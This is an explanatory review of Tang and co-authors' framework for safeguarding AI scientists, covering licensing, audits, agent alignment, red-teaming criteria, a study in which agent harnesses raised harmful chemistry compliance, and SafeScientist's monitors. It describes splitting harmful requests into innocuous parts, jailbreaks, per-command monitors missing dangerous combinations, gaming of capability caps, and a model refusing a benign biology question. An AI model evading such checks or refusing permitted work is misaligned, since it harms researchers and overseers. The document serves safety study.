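# Tang and co-authors' framework for safeguarding AI scientists through human regulation, agent alignment and environmental feedback

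## What do Tang and his co-authors propose, and why put safety before autonomy?

An AI scientist is a system that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to plan research and carry out the steps with scientific software or laboratory equipment. If connected to a robot, it can run a chemical reaction that a chatbot could only describe. Two early examples, the 2023 chemistry systems Coscientist and ChemCrow, each gave a language model access to chemists' tools. Later systems have taken on whole research projects. Scientific American reported that a system by Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, and his colleagues wrote a paper with no human involvement. According to the magazine, the paper was mediocre but passed peer review for a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference.

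In February 2024, Xiangru Tang of Yale University and twelve co-authors posted a preprint on what could go wrong with AI scientists, which they called "scientific agents". In *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), they argued that researchers should get the risks under control before giving these systems more freedom to act. The paper went to workshops at two machine-learning conferences, ICLR in 2024 and, under a new title, ICML in 2025. *Nature Communications* published the journal version, *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), on 18 September 2025, with Dov Greenbaum as a fourteenth author. It kept the thesis and overall framework and added much operational detail.

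The framework has three parts, which cover people, the agent and the agent's environment. Human regulation covers training, certification, licences and audits for those who build and use AI scientists. Agent alignment means making the agent pursue what people intend and avoid harmful actions. The third part, agent regulation and environmental feedback, limits which tools an agent may use and when, and uses feedback from the physical world, the law and the state of science about the effects of its actions. Near the end, Tang and colleagues call regulation, access controls and privacy technologies with provable guarantees the most effective defences, and warn that technical safeguards alone might give false assurance.

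### How a small error becomes a physical hazard

Tang and colleagues describe an AI scientist as having five modules: a language model, a planning module that breaks a task into smaller steps, an action module that executes them, external tools such as robotic arms or molecular design software, and a memory and knowledge store that keeps the results for the next round. To find a new biochemical mechanism, the system might search biological databases, use the language model to propose pathways, and have robots test them in repeated rounds.

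An error in one module can pass through all the others. Suppose the language model supplies a plausible but wrong reaction temperature. The planning module writes it into the procedure. The knowledge store may have no information on the compound's stability or toxicity that would contradict the plan, so the action module sends the command to the equipment. A chatbot's wrong number would stay on a screen until a chemist read it, but here the error may cause a spill or an explosion before anyone checks it.

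A hazard can also arise even when every step is correct. Tang and colleagues compare chemistry with programming, where code can be free of syntax errors and still behave unexpectedly when it runs. A synthesis can follow the right procedure and still give off a toxic gas. Experienced chemists often anticipate such hazards, but an AI scientist may lack that ability.

These cases are hypothetical. Tang and colleagues cite no laboratory accident that an AI scientist has caused, and they do not estimate how often such accidents would happen. The mechanism is still believable, since automated equipment does execute wrong commands.

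Tang and his co-authors classify risks by the user's intent, the scientific domain and what is harmed. A user may openly ask for help doing harm, "divide and conquer" by requesting innocuous components that add up to something dangerous, or unintentionally cause harm as a side effect of a legitimate task. The domains are chemical, biological, radiological, physical (a robot that malfunctions or strikes someone) and informational (leaked patient data, false findings). The 2024 preprint also described a separate class for emerging technologies such as nanomaterials and quantum computing. The 2025 article still names that class in its overview, but its detailed list puts nanomaterials under chemistry. The harm may affect the natural environment, human health, or society and the economy, where the concerns are lost jobs and unequal access to scientific advances.

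Tang and his co-authors acknowledge that the classes overlap, since a misinformation campaign might concern a particular chemical. The classification by intent is the most useful because it shows which safeguard can catch which problem. A filter on requests may stop a user who asks for a chemical weapon, but it will have trouble with one who asks for the components on separate days, and it can't catch harm that follows from an innocent request. The scheme is much less useful for deciding what to worry about first, because it lists both job displacement and the dangerous modification of a pathogen without rating the likelihood or severity of either.

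### The argument for risk control first

Tang and colleagues put safety before autonomy because AI scientists act in laboratories and on living systems. These have many interlocking parts, so a small error can grow into a large hazard. They also expect monitoring to get harder for people as AI scientists approach or surpass human ability.

Whether an action is safe depends on its context. Heating a flask, for example, can be routine or reckless depending on the mixture inside, but a monitor that reads each command separately would treat both cases as harmless. Tang and colleagues therefore want to shift the emphasis from output safety, which concerns whether what a system says is harmless, to behavioural safety, which concerns whether its actions are harmless in their context. This distinction is the most useful idea in the paper because it explains why a decade of work on keeping chatbots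 from saying harmful things doesn't simply carry over to AI scientists. An AI scientist could pass every test of what it says and still combine two reagents that are dangerous together.

Existing safeguards, they go on, leave four gaps.

Developers seldom limit what an AI scientist can do. The remedy is to set a finite list of permitted actions in advance. Tang and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program that, by their account, lets a coding agent read files but not write them. In the 2024 preprint, the corresponding gap mostly concerned the tools, which might lack access restrictions or be open to manipulation. By 2025, it came first in the list of gaps and concerned the agent's freedom of action.

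There are also few models built specifically to control risk. Tang and his co-authors name only one, SciGuard, a 2023 agent that screens for misuse of AI in science and uses long-term memory to improve its screening. Other developers mostly filter inputs or have a language model monitor the agent. ChemCrow, for example, includes a tool that reviews users' requests for hazardous syntheses. CLAIRify, a system for chemistry robots, went further in the direction Tang and colleagues favour. According to the 2024 preprint, its designers constrained the order of synthesis steps and restricted the robot's movements so that it wouldn't spill vials in transit.

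AI scientists also lack the expert knowledge needed to plan experiments properly and recognise hazards in advance. The last gap is in testing. SciMT-Safety, the benchmark created by SciGuard's developers, measures harmlessness by whether a model refuses malicious requests. An agent could refuse all of them, get a perfect harmlessness score, and still release dangerous gas while carrying out a legitimate request.

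From all this Tang and colleagues conclude that developers "must prioritize risk control over autonomous capabilities".

The gaps show that safeguards lag behind, but putting safety before autonomy also requires assuming that more autonomy adds risk faster than safeguards developed alongside it would remove risk. That's plausible for a robot handling pathogens. It is much less plausible for an AI scientist that only runs computations, since a wrong step there usually wastes computer time, although false or poisoned findings can still end up being used in medicine.

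Several of the hazards arise because agents aren't capable enough. Tang and colleagues write that agents' "limited capabilities" can lead them to misuse tools by accident, and the knowledge gap is also a lack of competence. If so, some gains in capability, such as better knowledge of chemistry, also make agents safer. Elsewhere they hold that unintended problems become more likely as systems grow more intelligent, and they cite research on deceptive strategies in language models. Both claims could be true of different failures. But in that case the priority stated in the introduction, "safeguarding over the pursuit of more powerful capabilities", is too broad. The title's version, safeguarding over *autonomy*, is easier to defend because it lets a system learn all the chemistry it can while people are slow to give it control of a laboratory.

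### How much priority, and at what cost?

Read strictly, putting risk control first would mean that no gain in productivity could justify any added risk, a standard no working laboratory meets. In the same paragraph, Tang and colleagues also write that "we must balance autonomy with security", which is a different rule because it lets a large enough benefit justify some risk. The sentence between these two statements may reconcile them, since it rules out autonomy that brings "serious risks and vulnerabilities". Perhaps developers may weigh lesser risks against benefits but may not accept serious ones, whatever the benefit.

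That would be a sensible rule and is probably what the authors mean. It needs a limit on acceptable risk, but they set none and give no procedure for setting one. Two laboratories could accept the whole argument and still differ a hundredfold on how likely a toxic release must be, per thousand unattended syntheses, to count as a serious risk. In the 2024 preprint, Tang and his co-authors leaned more openly towards balancing safety against capability, calling in their conclusion for safety "without significantly compromising the capacity of autonomous scientific agents". They dropped that sentence from the 2025 article without adding a firmer standard.

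Tang and colleagues compound the problem by writing that their analysis doesn't currently apply to "robustly designed" AI scientists with comprehensive safety measures and domain expertise. They report in their own survey that specialised risk control barely exists and that the tests cover only refusals, so almost no systems should have qualified for this exemption at the time of writing. But they give no test for qualifying, so any developer can claim to be exempt. They may have included the exemption to avoid accusing any particular product, but using it to decide who needs safeguards would defeat the purpose.

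Delay also does harm if AI scientists can speed up the search for treatments. People who would have benefited from an earlier discovery lose out with each delay, whether or not the accident it guarded against would ever have happened. Tang and colleagues grant that autonomy can raise productivity across the sciences and that more thorough checks slow a system down, but they don't try to weigh the loss from delay.

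Tang and his co-authors propose an interim arrangement that was absent from the 2024 preprint. Experts would watch more closely in fields where automated safeguards are still immature, and AI scientists would work autonomously only in well-understood, lower-risk settings whose limits people have tested and reviewed. This keeps a fair part of the benefit of autonomy, since a great deal of laboratory work is repetitive and well characterised. It keeps less of the benefit that people are most excited about, because discovery happens in areas that are not yet well characterised. The rule therefore keeps a human expert involved where an autonomous scientist would be most valuable. That restriction seems justified for work with pathogens or explosives, but it may not be for screening battery materials in software.

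Putting safety before autonomy also gives up less if full autonomy was never the right aim. In *AI agents are 'aeroplanes for the mind'*, a comment piece in *Nature*, Wang (2026) argues that the main goal should be platforms that preserve creativity, responsibility and surprise, rather than complete automation. This argument supports keeping scientists involved even in work that poses no physical danger. The disagreement over pace continues. According to the roundup *Five Things (May 23, 2026)*, when *Nature* published three papers on AI scientists in May 2026, it also ran an editorial and a comment piece that pushed back on the whole project.

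### What kind of evidence the article offers

The 2025 article is a perspective, a journal format for argued opinion, and it relies on reasoning, examples and a survey of other people's work. Some of its sentences suggest that the framework has also been built and tested. Tang and colleagues write that it "implements" graduated autonomy (starting an agent on restricted tasks and giving it more freedom as it meets safety measures), a layered system of oversight and a multi-level system for validating decisions. They also describe how "our simulated environments" are evaluated, and report that "initial validation tests" on chemical synthesis agents show that their criteria for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) are effective.

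The main text gives no data for any of this. It doesn't name the agents tested, give the number of trials, report a result or describe a laboratory in which the framework runs. The authors also write that they "neither developed nor tested specific exploits" against existing AI scientists. That is hard to reconcile with having red-teamed chemical synthesis agents, unless they tested their own agents or stopped short of real attacks. It is safest to read "implements" as "would include". The 2024 preprint contains none of these sentences and makes its proposals in the conditional, which is more appropriate. Its one demonstration, a printed example, showed that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) could get a chatbot to begin helping with the synthesis of an illegal drug, which few people doubted.

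None of this refutes the argument, which can be sound without experiments, but the article is not evidence that the framework works.

### Stronger and parallel positions

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as users cede more control to an agent. They conclude that developers should never build a fully autonomous agent, meaning a system that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave some control with a human. By this standard, an AI scientist with a fixed list of permitted actions would be acceptable, but one that kept earning more freedom might eventually become fully autonomous. Tang and colleagues set no limit on how much freedom an agent can earn.

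Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that, despite its name, is nearly the opposite of an AI scientist. It is meant for understanding rather than acting, according to *Beyond AGI*, UNU's summary of the proposal. To keep it from becoming an agent, they propose methods such as a training objective that doesn't depend on interacting with the real world, or restricting the system to counterfactual queries, which are questions about what would happen under some supposed condition. In terms of the five modules, this removes the action module and the tools, which every physical hazard described above depends on. People would then have to do the experiments, and a malicious user could still act on a good explanation.

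Tang and colleagues want safeguards first and then more freedom, an order since proposed for the most advanced AI in general. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive threshold. They also say that AI already speeds up discovery and helps to find treatments, and that building smarter AI is imperative, so like Tang and colleagues they want to keep the benefits while putting safeguards first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory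 that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That's harsh, but the proposal gives no numbers for its thresholds, and the same complaint applies to Tang and colleagues.

Altman and Brockman do at least suggest a yardstick, perplexity (also called pretraining loss), which scores how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared measures and published his company's own figures, but pointed out that the score doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against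 a Single AI Speed Limit*, illustrates how large this omission is with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. He also relays Anthropic's worry that a cap on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that such a cap would do some good as one measure among several, but that developers could game it.

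Perplexity is an especially poor safety measure for AI scientists because it doesn't reflect the tools a system can use. Two systems built on the same language model have the same perplexity, even if one has read-only access to a protein database and the other has a robotic arm and reagents. A useful threshold for the second system would have to measure what it can do with that equipment and how often it does it safely. Tang and colleagues would give an agent more freedom "as safety metrics are met", but they don't say which metrics.

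## Who would need a licence, and who would check how AI scientists are used?

Human regulation, the first part of the framework, would require both developers and users to qualify before an AI scientist starts work. Tang and his co-authors rewrote much of this part between 2024 and 2025. The new version protects researchers' privacy better but is worse at catching a researcher who means harm.

### Rules for the people who build AI scientists

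In their 2025 article, Tang and colleagues compare developers with car makers, who must meet safety standards and certification requirements before producing vehicles. Under their proposal, developers would likewise need a certificate before building an AI scientist. They would follow an internationally recognised code of ethics and take mandatory training in ethical AI development, including its effects on society. Their own staff and independent auditors would regularly assess the system's security during development. Developers would also keep detailed logs of their work, their algorithms and how they reached decisions, which auditors could inspect.

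The certificate is new in the 2025 article. In the 2024 preprint, Tang and colleagues wanted an independent board to check each system at several stages of development for bias, ethical problems and ways to misuse it. In the article, they replace the board with a looser mix of international standards, regional certification bodies, automated tests and peer review, and concede that worldwide enforcement "remains challenging". The new arrangement looks worse, because the ways to misuse an AI scientist depend on its tools, which a developer may not have chosen when applying for a certificate.

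The comparison with cars also covers two different systems. In the European Union, an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator tests some of them afterwards. Both systems apply to the car, and neither requires a licence to design one. Anyone certifying developers would have to assess them before they had built anything to test.

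It is also unclear who counts as the developer. A capable graduate student could build a system like ChemCrow from an existing language model. If one company supplies the model and a university group connects it to a robotic arm, the physical hazard comes from the combination. Certifying only the company would miss that hazard, while certifying everyone who connects a tool to a model would cover thousands of research groups. The duty should probably fall on whoever connects the model to equipment that can hurt someone, but neither version settles this.

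### One chemist under both sets of rules

Suppose a university chemist wants an AI scientist to design new pesticides and have a robot make and test them. Her purpose is legitimate, but some pesticides are close chemical relatives of nerve agents, so outsiders have reason to care what she does. In both versions of the framework, she would take a course, pass a test on responsible use and receive a licence, which the 2025 article compares to a driving licence. Neither version names the body that would issue it or specifies whether a licence to work on pesticides would also cover viruses.

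Under the 2024 rules, she might also have to send a proposal listing her objectives and the potential risks to an institutional review board (IRB), the kind of committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Once she had approval, the system would record each session under her licence number. Auditors would review the logs regularly, and she could lose the licence for irresponsible use.

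Under the 2025 rules, specialists in AI safety assess the project with a standard protocol, so the committee no longer relies on the researcher's own account of the dangers. This is an improvement, since she may not know what an unfamiliar system could do and has a reason to play down the risks. Her university's IRB, whose members have trained in AI safety, remains the main overseer. Outside monitors see only aggregated figures and anonymised patterns of use, and only a critical safety incident requires a detailed external review.

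The 2025 article's introduction still includes "ongoing audits of usage logs". Perhaps the university would keep logs with names and outsiders would see only totals. But the article no longer mentions recording sessions under a licence number or revoking a licence.

### What anonymity protects and what it hides

There is a good case for privacy, because the chemist's logs would reveal unpublished compounds, failed syntheses and half-formed ideas that a competitor would like to see. If she expected strangers to read everything, she might do her most original work on a system outside the scheme.

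Fear of punishment can also stop people from reporting their own mistakes. To deal with this, American aviation runs an error-reporting system alongside its licensing system. NASA collects pilots' error reports and removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, but it can still take away a pilot's licence for deliberate or reckless conduct. In 2025, Tang and his co-authors adopted something like the reporting system and dropped licensing.

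The loss matters most when a user splits a harmful project into innocuous requests. If a dangerous product needs ten components, each with ordinary uses, the monthly totals are the same whether ten chemists each ask for a different component or one chemist asks for all ten. An auditor who sees only totals can't tell the two cases apart. Incident reports don't help either, because every step may go smoothly until the project is finished.

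The provable privacy guarantees that Tang and colleagues favour would make this worse. They don't name one, but the best known is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect what an outsider sees. If two sets of logs differ only in one user's records, the probability of any given output from the first can be at most e^ε times its probability from the second, where a smaller ε means more privacy. This limit also applies to alarms. With ε = 0.1, an alarm that goes off by mistake 1% of the time could go off at most about 1.1% of the time when a malicious user is present. By design, an auditor who saw only that alarm would have almost no way to detect a lone offender.

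A licensing body also can't withdraw a licence if it can't connect the misuse with a licence-holder. The university might be able to make that connection, but it would then have to report one of its own researchers, and it would see only what she did there. If she worked at two universities, neither would have the whole record.

A workable compromise would be to give each user a code that stays the same across sessions and institutions. Auditors could see that one person had asked for all ten components, but could learn who it was only under conditions set in advance. Users would lose some privacy, since a specialist could often guess the person from the topic, but much less would be exposed than with open logs.

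Recent cases support keeping some link to the user. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, reported that Anthropic had disrupted five potential instances of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances dangerous viruses to study them. Anthropic concluded that safe access would need "account and institutional signals" to verify that users are legitimate, and enough retained data to identify misuse. It also attributed significant research of this kind to state actors who routinely evade its access controls. A licence might not stop them, because a hostile state can give them a real laboratory and real credentials.

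### How the proposal fits existing law

American IRBs are a bad fit for this job. They work under the Common Rule, the federal regulation covering research that involves living people or their identifiable information. The pesticide project involves neither, so an IRB would have no reason to review it unless the university broadened the board's role.

Even then, 45 CFR 46.111, which sets the criteria for approval, would limit what the board could consider. An IRB must weigh the risks to subjects against the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge, but it should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among those risks. The board could therefore credit a project for the value of a new compound without counting the chance that someone later turns it into a weapon. It would also leave out more immediate harms, such as a laboratory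 explosion that injures technicians, because the technicians aren't research subjects.

The restriction applies to the IRB's own judgement of risk and doesn't stop a university from reviewing the same project in another way. The next section of the regulation, 46.112, lets university officials review and reject research that an IRB has approved. Stanford has already built a separate process for AI research, described in *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021). Applicants for certain grants had to set out their project's risks to society, and a panel had to review their plans before they received the money. Many universities also have biosafety committees that review work with recombinant DNA. The "specialized committees" of the 2025 article could therefore exist under current American law, but they should be new committees or extensions of the biosafety ones, not IRBs.

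European law leaves a different gap. Tang and colleagues mention that EU-wide AI rules have started to take effect, but not that Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". An AI scientist that a university builds only for its own chemists fits that description well. A general-purpose model does not, and under recital 25 other AI systems remain covered even when researchers use them. The company that makes the underlying model therefore has duties under the Act, but the group that connects it to a robotic arm may have none.

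Article 2 also exempts research and testing on AI systems before they reach the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as conditions outside a laboratory. That definition makes sense for most software, but an AI scientist can cause harm inside a laboratory. Even a commercial system that fell within the Act wouldn't automatically face the strict rules for high-risk uses, because Annex III doesn't list laboratory research among them. Workplace safety and chemicals law would still apply to the experiment, but European lawmakers would have to add any licence for the chemist or certificate for the developer.

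### The argument over licensing

The best-known case for licensing AI concerns the most capable general models, not scientists. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They doubt that self-regulation will be enough, so they propose safety standards, registration and reporting to inform regulators, and enforcement powers, which might include licences to deploy or even develop a frontier model. For AI scientists, the argument supports the developer's certificate more than the user's licence.

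Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that the cost of building capable models falls too fast for a licence to keep them from people who would misuse them. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, so that one flaw could affect everyone. They preferred to strengthen defences where harm would occur.

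A small test supports them on feasibility. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (September 2026), a researcher asked two Anthropic models and four leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, about a laboratory method for clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the others answered, and a molecular biologist scored the best open-weight reports at 85% and the older Claude Opus 5's at 75%. One of those open-weight reports cost five cents. The test illustrates how easily a user can avoid a restriction on one company's model, though it doesn't measure the danger, because it used a single question about a benign technique.

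This objection is much weaker against a licence for equipment, because far fewer people can copy a robotic laboratory than a model's weights. Tang and co-authors' proposal would be stronger if it required a licence for robotic laboratories but not for purely computational systems.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined whether governments could make disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing work. A licensing agency needs a usable standard for who passes and staff able to apply it, and AI has no settled version of either. A licence may also protect established firms from newcomers. The user's licence is vulnerable to the first problem, because someone can know the rules of responsible use and still be unable to spot a dangerous synthesis. A test of those rules would not check practical skill as a driving test does.

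The two sides still disagree. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extended their argument, favouring resilience (the ability to withstand and recover from harm) over restricting who has AI. California chose disclosure over licences. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Calls for stronger control have continued. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for high-end national security risks.

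### Companies already decide who gets access

The nearest thing to a licence in 2026 comes from the companies that sell the models. On 16 April 2026, OpenAI announced GPT‑Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery that only approved organisations could use (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). To qualify, an organisation had to do legitimate research with clear public benefit, have proper governance and controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. The first customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. Access began with American enterprise customers and opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

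OpenAI relies heavily on this vetting. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained the June version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help with biological weapons. Trusted access was the primary safeguard, and OpenAI didn't use automated monitors to block unsafe answers as the model produced them. The company checks that non-government applicants are genuine businesses, then watches for misuse with automated classifiers, signals from accounts and organisations, and in some cases specialist review. It can ask customers for information and restrict or revoke their access.

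OpenAI has a separate programme with more detailed terms for its mainline models. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an applicant must have a research purpose consistent with its institution's mission. OpenAI also asks the applicant to attest that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk and a named person responsible for overseeing access. The applicant must tell OpenAI about suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI may suspend access "in its sole discretion".

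Anthropic similarly vets users whose output its classifiers don't restrict, manually checking whether the organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps information secure. Some individuals must also show a government photo ID to use certain capabilities, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. The ID check doesn't assess their knowledge of chemistry.

The pesticide chemist couldn't apply to OpenAI in her own name. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, eligible academic laboratories have been able to apply as a group since October 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, if an American university has no enterprise agreement, the principal investigator or another designated leader applies for the laboratory, and approval doesn't extend to the rest of the university. Access comes in two tiers.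 Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. Research gives access to the more capable models and needs a further review.

None of these published criteria includes an examination like the one Tang and colleagues propose. The chemist would hold a public licence herself and could take it to another employer or another company's system. A company's approval covers only its own products, and she depends on her institution to get it. Someone without a suitable institution has no obvious way to get approved, even if they are competent. The company also profits from the customers it approves, and a rejected applicant can't count on the independent appeal that a public licensing system could provide.

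One advantage of company vetting over the 2025 rules is that OpenAI can link suspicious use to a particular customer and cut that customer off, which is much closer to what the 2024 preprint proposes. A public agency could set the criteria and hear appeals while companies did the daily monitoring. This would address the conflict of interest without requiring a new regulator to read millions of sessions.

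### Checking what the laboratory makes

*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, puts the controls elsewhere. It distinguishes help with information from the ability to carry out experiments. Current AI scientists are increasingly good at long plans and at running structured workflows through software or robots, but they still struggle with manual skills that are hard to write down, ambiguous physical results and open-ended troubleshooting. They therefore help some people far more than others, and the near-term worry is a group that combines an agent with a laboratory already set up for automated work. The paper singles out well-funded non-state groups and some forms of attack on agriculture.

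It recommends governing the "execution layer", the point where a plan becomes a physical product. This means stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders, better surveillance for outbreaks, and more investment in AI-assisted defence. A DNA supplier can check an order whether the customer used GPT-Rosalind, a downloaded model or no AI at all, so switching to a downloaded model would not avoid this check, as it could with many licences. Screening can also catch part of a project divided among suppliers if they compare their orders.

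Bettelheim and Owens reported that researchers have warned that AI models can design genetic sequences that evade DNA screening software. A group that can make its own DNA may also avoid screening by not placing an order. DNA screening does not cover pesticides or nerve agents, for which the equivalent control is on ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lists toxic chemicals and precursors that governments must monitor, so a chemist who wanted one of them would face a check on the material even if her AI scientist had planned the synthesis without a licence.

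## Can an AI scientist be trained to avoid harmful courses of action?

Agent alignment, the second part of the framework, concerns the AI scientist itself, whereas licences and audits govern people. The AI scientist should avoid harm even when its user makes a mistake. Tang and colleagues distinguish between aligning the language model and aligning the agent that developers build around it. Methods for aligning the model already exist, but those for the agent are mostly still proposals.

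### Harmless steps that add up to harm

To align the language model, developers can filter harmful or illegal material out of its training data. They can apply Constitutional AI, an Anthropic technique in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. They can also use knowledge editing, which changes selected parts of a trained model to remove harmful responses without retraining it from scratch.

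These techniques mainly affect what the model says. An agent can also cause harm through a series of actions that each look fine. Suppose it rinses one vessel with bleach and another with acid, then empties both into the same waste bottle. Both rinses are routine, and a filter that checks each command separately would let every step through, but the mixture gives off chlorine gas.

Tang and colleagues therefore want agents to learn how experts go about their work. In their example, a biologist studying a genetic variant consults the literature, analyses similar variants and works out how genes interact. They argue that an agent can't learn this kind of sequential judgement from a simple prompt or an output filter.

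### Learning from experts at work

Tang and co-authors propose that developers collect step-by-step records of how experts carry out research. Specialists would give feedback on sequences of actions, much as self-driving cars learn from real driving. Reward models would score whole research strategies as well as single actions, and the agent would learn during training to repeat what scores well.

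Records of how researchers work are scarce because researchers publish their results but rarely describe how they reached them. A paper usually leaves out the tool that a chemist tried and abandoned, or when she decided that a reaction was getting too hot. Tang and colleagues would collect this information by having observers watch experts while software logs their work, and by having experts label actions with their outcomes. An agent trained on these annotations might learn which mixtures react dangerously. It could also identify gaps in its knowledge and ask an expert for a demonstration. An expert would have to approve any action with too little data behind it before the agent could proceed.

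They would also generate synthetic data from templates that experts design and validate. They compare this to the courses where car makers test vehicles on obstacles and steep slopes. The scenarios needn't match any real experiment, and would include ambiguous instructions and long tasks with hidden hazards.

The synthetic scenarios may be the most valuable part, because records of good practice contain few accidents. If a chemist avoids mixing bleach with acid, her log doesn't record that decision, so an agent that copies the log may learn her steps without learning what she was avoiding. A template can include the mistake, but only if its designer thought of it. With just 30 tools, there are 810,000 possible sequences of four calls, before anyone chooses a temperature or a reagent. Experts can label only a tiny fraction of these, so the training has to carry over to sequences that nobody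 labelled.

The comparison with self-driving cars is therefore optimistic. Drivers repeat the same manoeuvres millions of times, whereas an AI scientist is most useful for experiments that nobody has done. Detailed logs would also expose the unpublished ideas that the 2025 rules on user monitoring are meant to protect. A university could train an agent on its own records, but the agent would learn one institution's habits, including the bad ones.

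A reward model that scores a whole strategy, such as a long research plan, also has to predict the plan's consequences. If it misses a hazard, training will reinforce the hazardous plan. Tang and colleagues themselves warn that AI systems may learn undesired behaviour when a badly specified training goal rewards it.

### What a good safety test would include

Tang and colleagues call for specialised red-teaming of AI scientists and give criteria for it. The scenarios should reflect realistic work in the field and get gradually harder, from a simple departure from protocol to a safety violation spread over many steps. They should also test how a safety measure in one field affects work in another. A chemical fume hood, for example, protects a chemist from vapours but can blow a pathogen out of the building. The testers need to know both security and the relevant science, and they have to monitor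 the agent's tool use and physical effects as well as its answers.

Tang and co-authors want benchmarks to cover more fields and more kinds of risk, and to measure tool use, awareness of risk and resistance to red-teaming. These requirements are sensible, but they set no passing score. They also leave out whether the agent still does harmless work when asked, which matters for the systems described below.

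### One model in five agents

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) use chemistry requests to show that a safe model doesn't guarantee a safe agent. They put four OpenAI models into five agent harnesses, which are the instructions, tools and software that turn a language model into an agent. The model's weights stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the harness.

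They sent each system 50 openly harmful requests, typically for ways to make a compound more toxic or corrosive. They tried each request three times, and GPT-5.5 judged whether the answers were harmful. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
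| CACTUS | 4 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Biomni | 24 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| STELLA | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| DrugAgent | 72 | 50 | 28 | 4 |

With 50 requests, a difference of two percentage points is a single request, so the small changes mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to one of the 50 requests on its own and to 36 of them in DrugAgent. These figures count only the worst of three answers to each request. Counting every answer separately lowers DrugAgent's rate to 50%, compared with 1.3% for the model alone.

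Greater scientific ability doesn't explain the pattern. On a set of hard science questions, ChemToolAgent raised GPT-5.2's score from 62% to 68% and DrugAgent lowered it to 28%, yet both made the model more compliant with harmful requests. STELLA raised the score to 76% without making the model more compliant. Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of a harness cause the change.

With GPT-6-Luna, harmful compliance didn't rise in any harness. That is encouraging, but on its own the model explicitly refused only 46% of the time, compared with 98.7% for GPT-5.2. In DrugAgent, GPT-6-Luna refused 8.7% of the time. It may have steered towards harmless answers without using the words the refusal detector matches, or it may have given incomplete or incorrect chemistry. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors won't be a durable safeguard as models improve.

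The study supports testing the whole agent and retesting it whenever developers change the model, instructions or tools. It doesn't examine the problem that Tang and colleagues stress most, because the requests were openly harmful and the judges scored the final answers.

### SafeScientist puts monitors around the agent

Kunlun Zhu, one of Tang's co-authors on the framework, led a team that built an AI scientist with safeguards at several stages. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which takes a research request, has several agents discuss it, uses scientific tools and writes a paper. The team presented the work in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

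SafeScientist has four monitors. The first screens the user's request with two separate checkers and rejects it if either flags it. The second watches the agents' discussion and intervenes on ethical grounds. The third checks how the system uses tools, using operating guidelines for each tool. The fourth reviews the finished paper against the ethical standards of leading conferences. None of these monitors trains the underlying model to behave differently, so SafeScientist tests supervision of an agent more than the training recipe.

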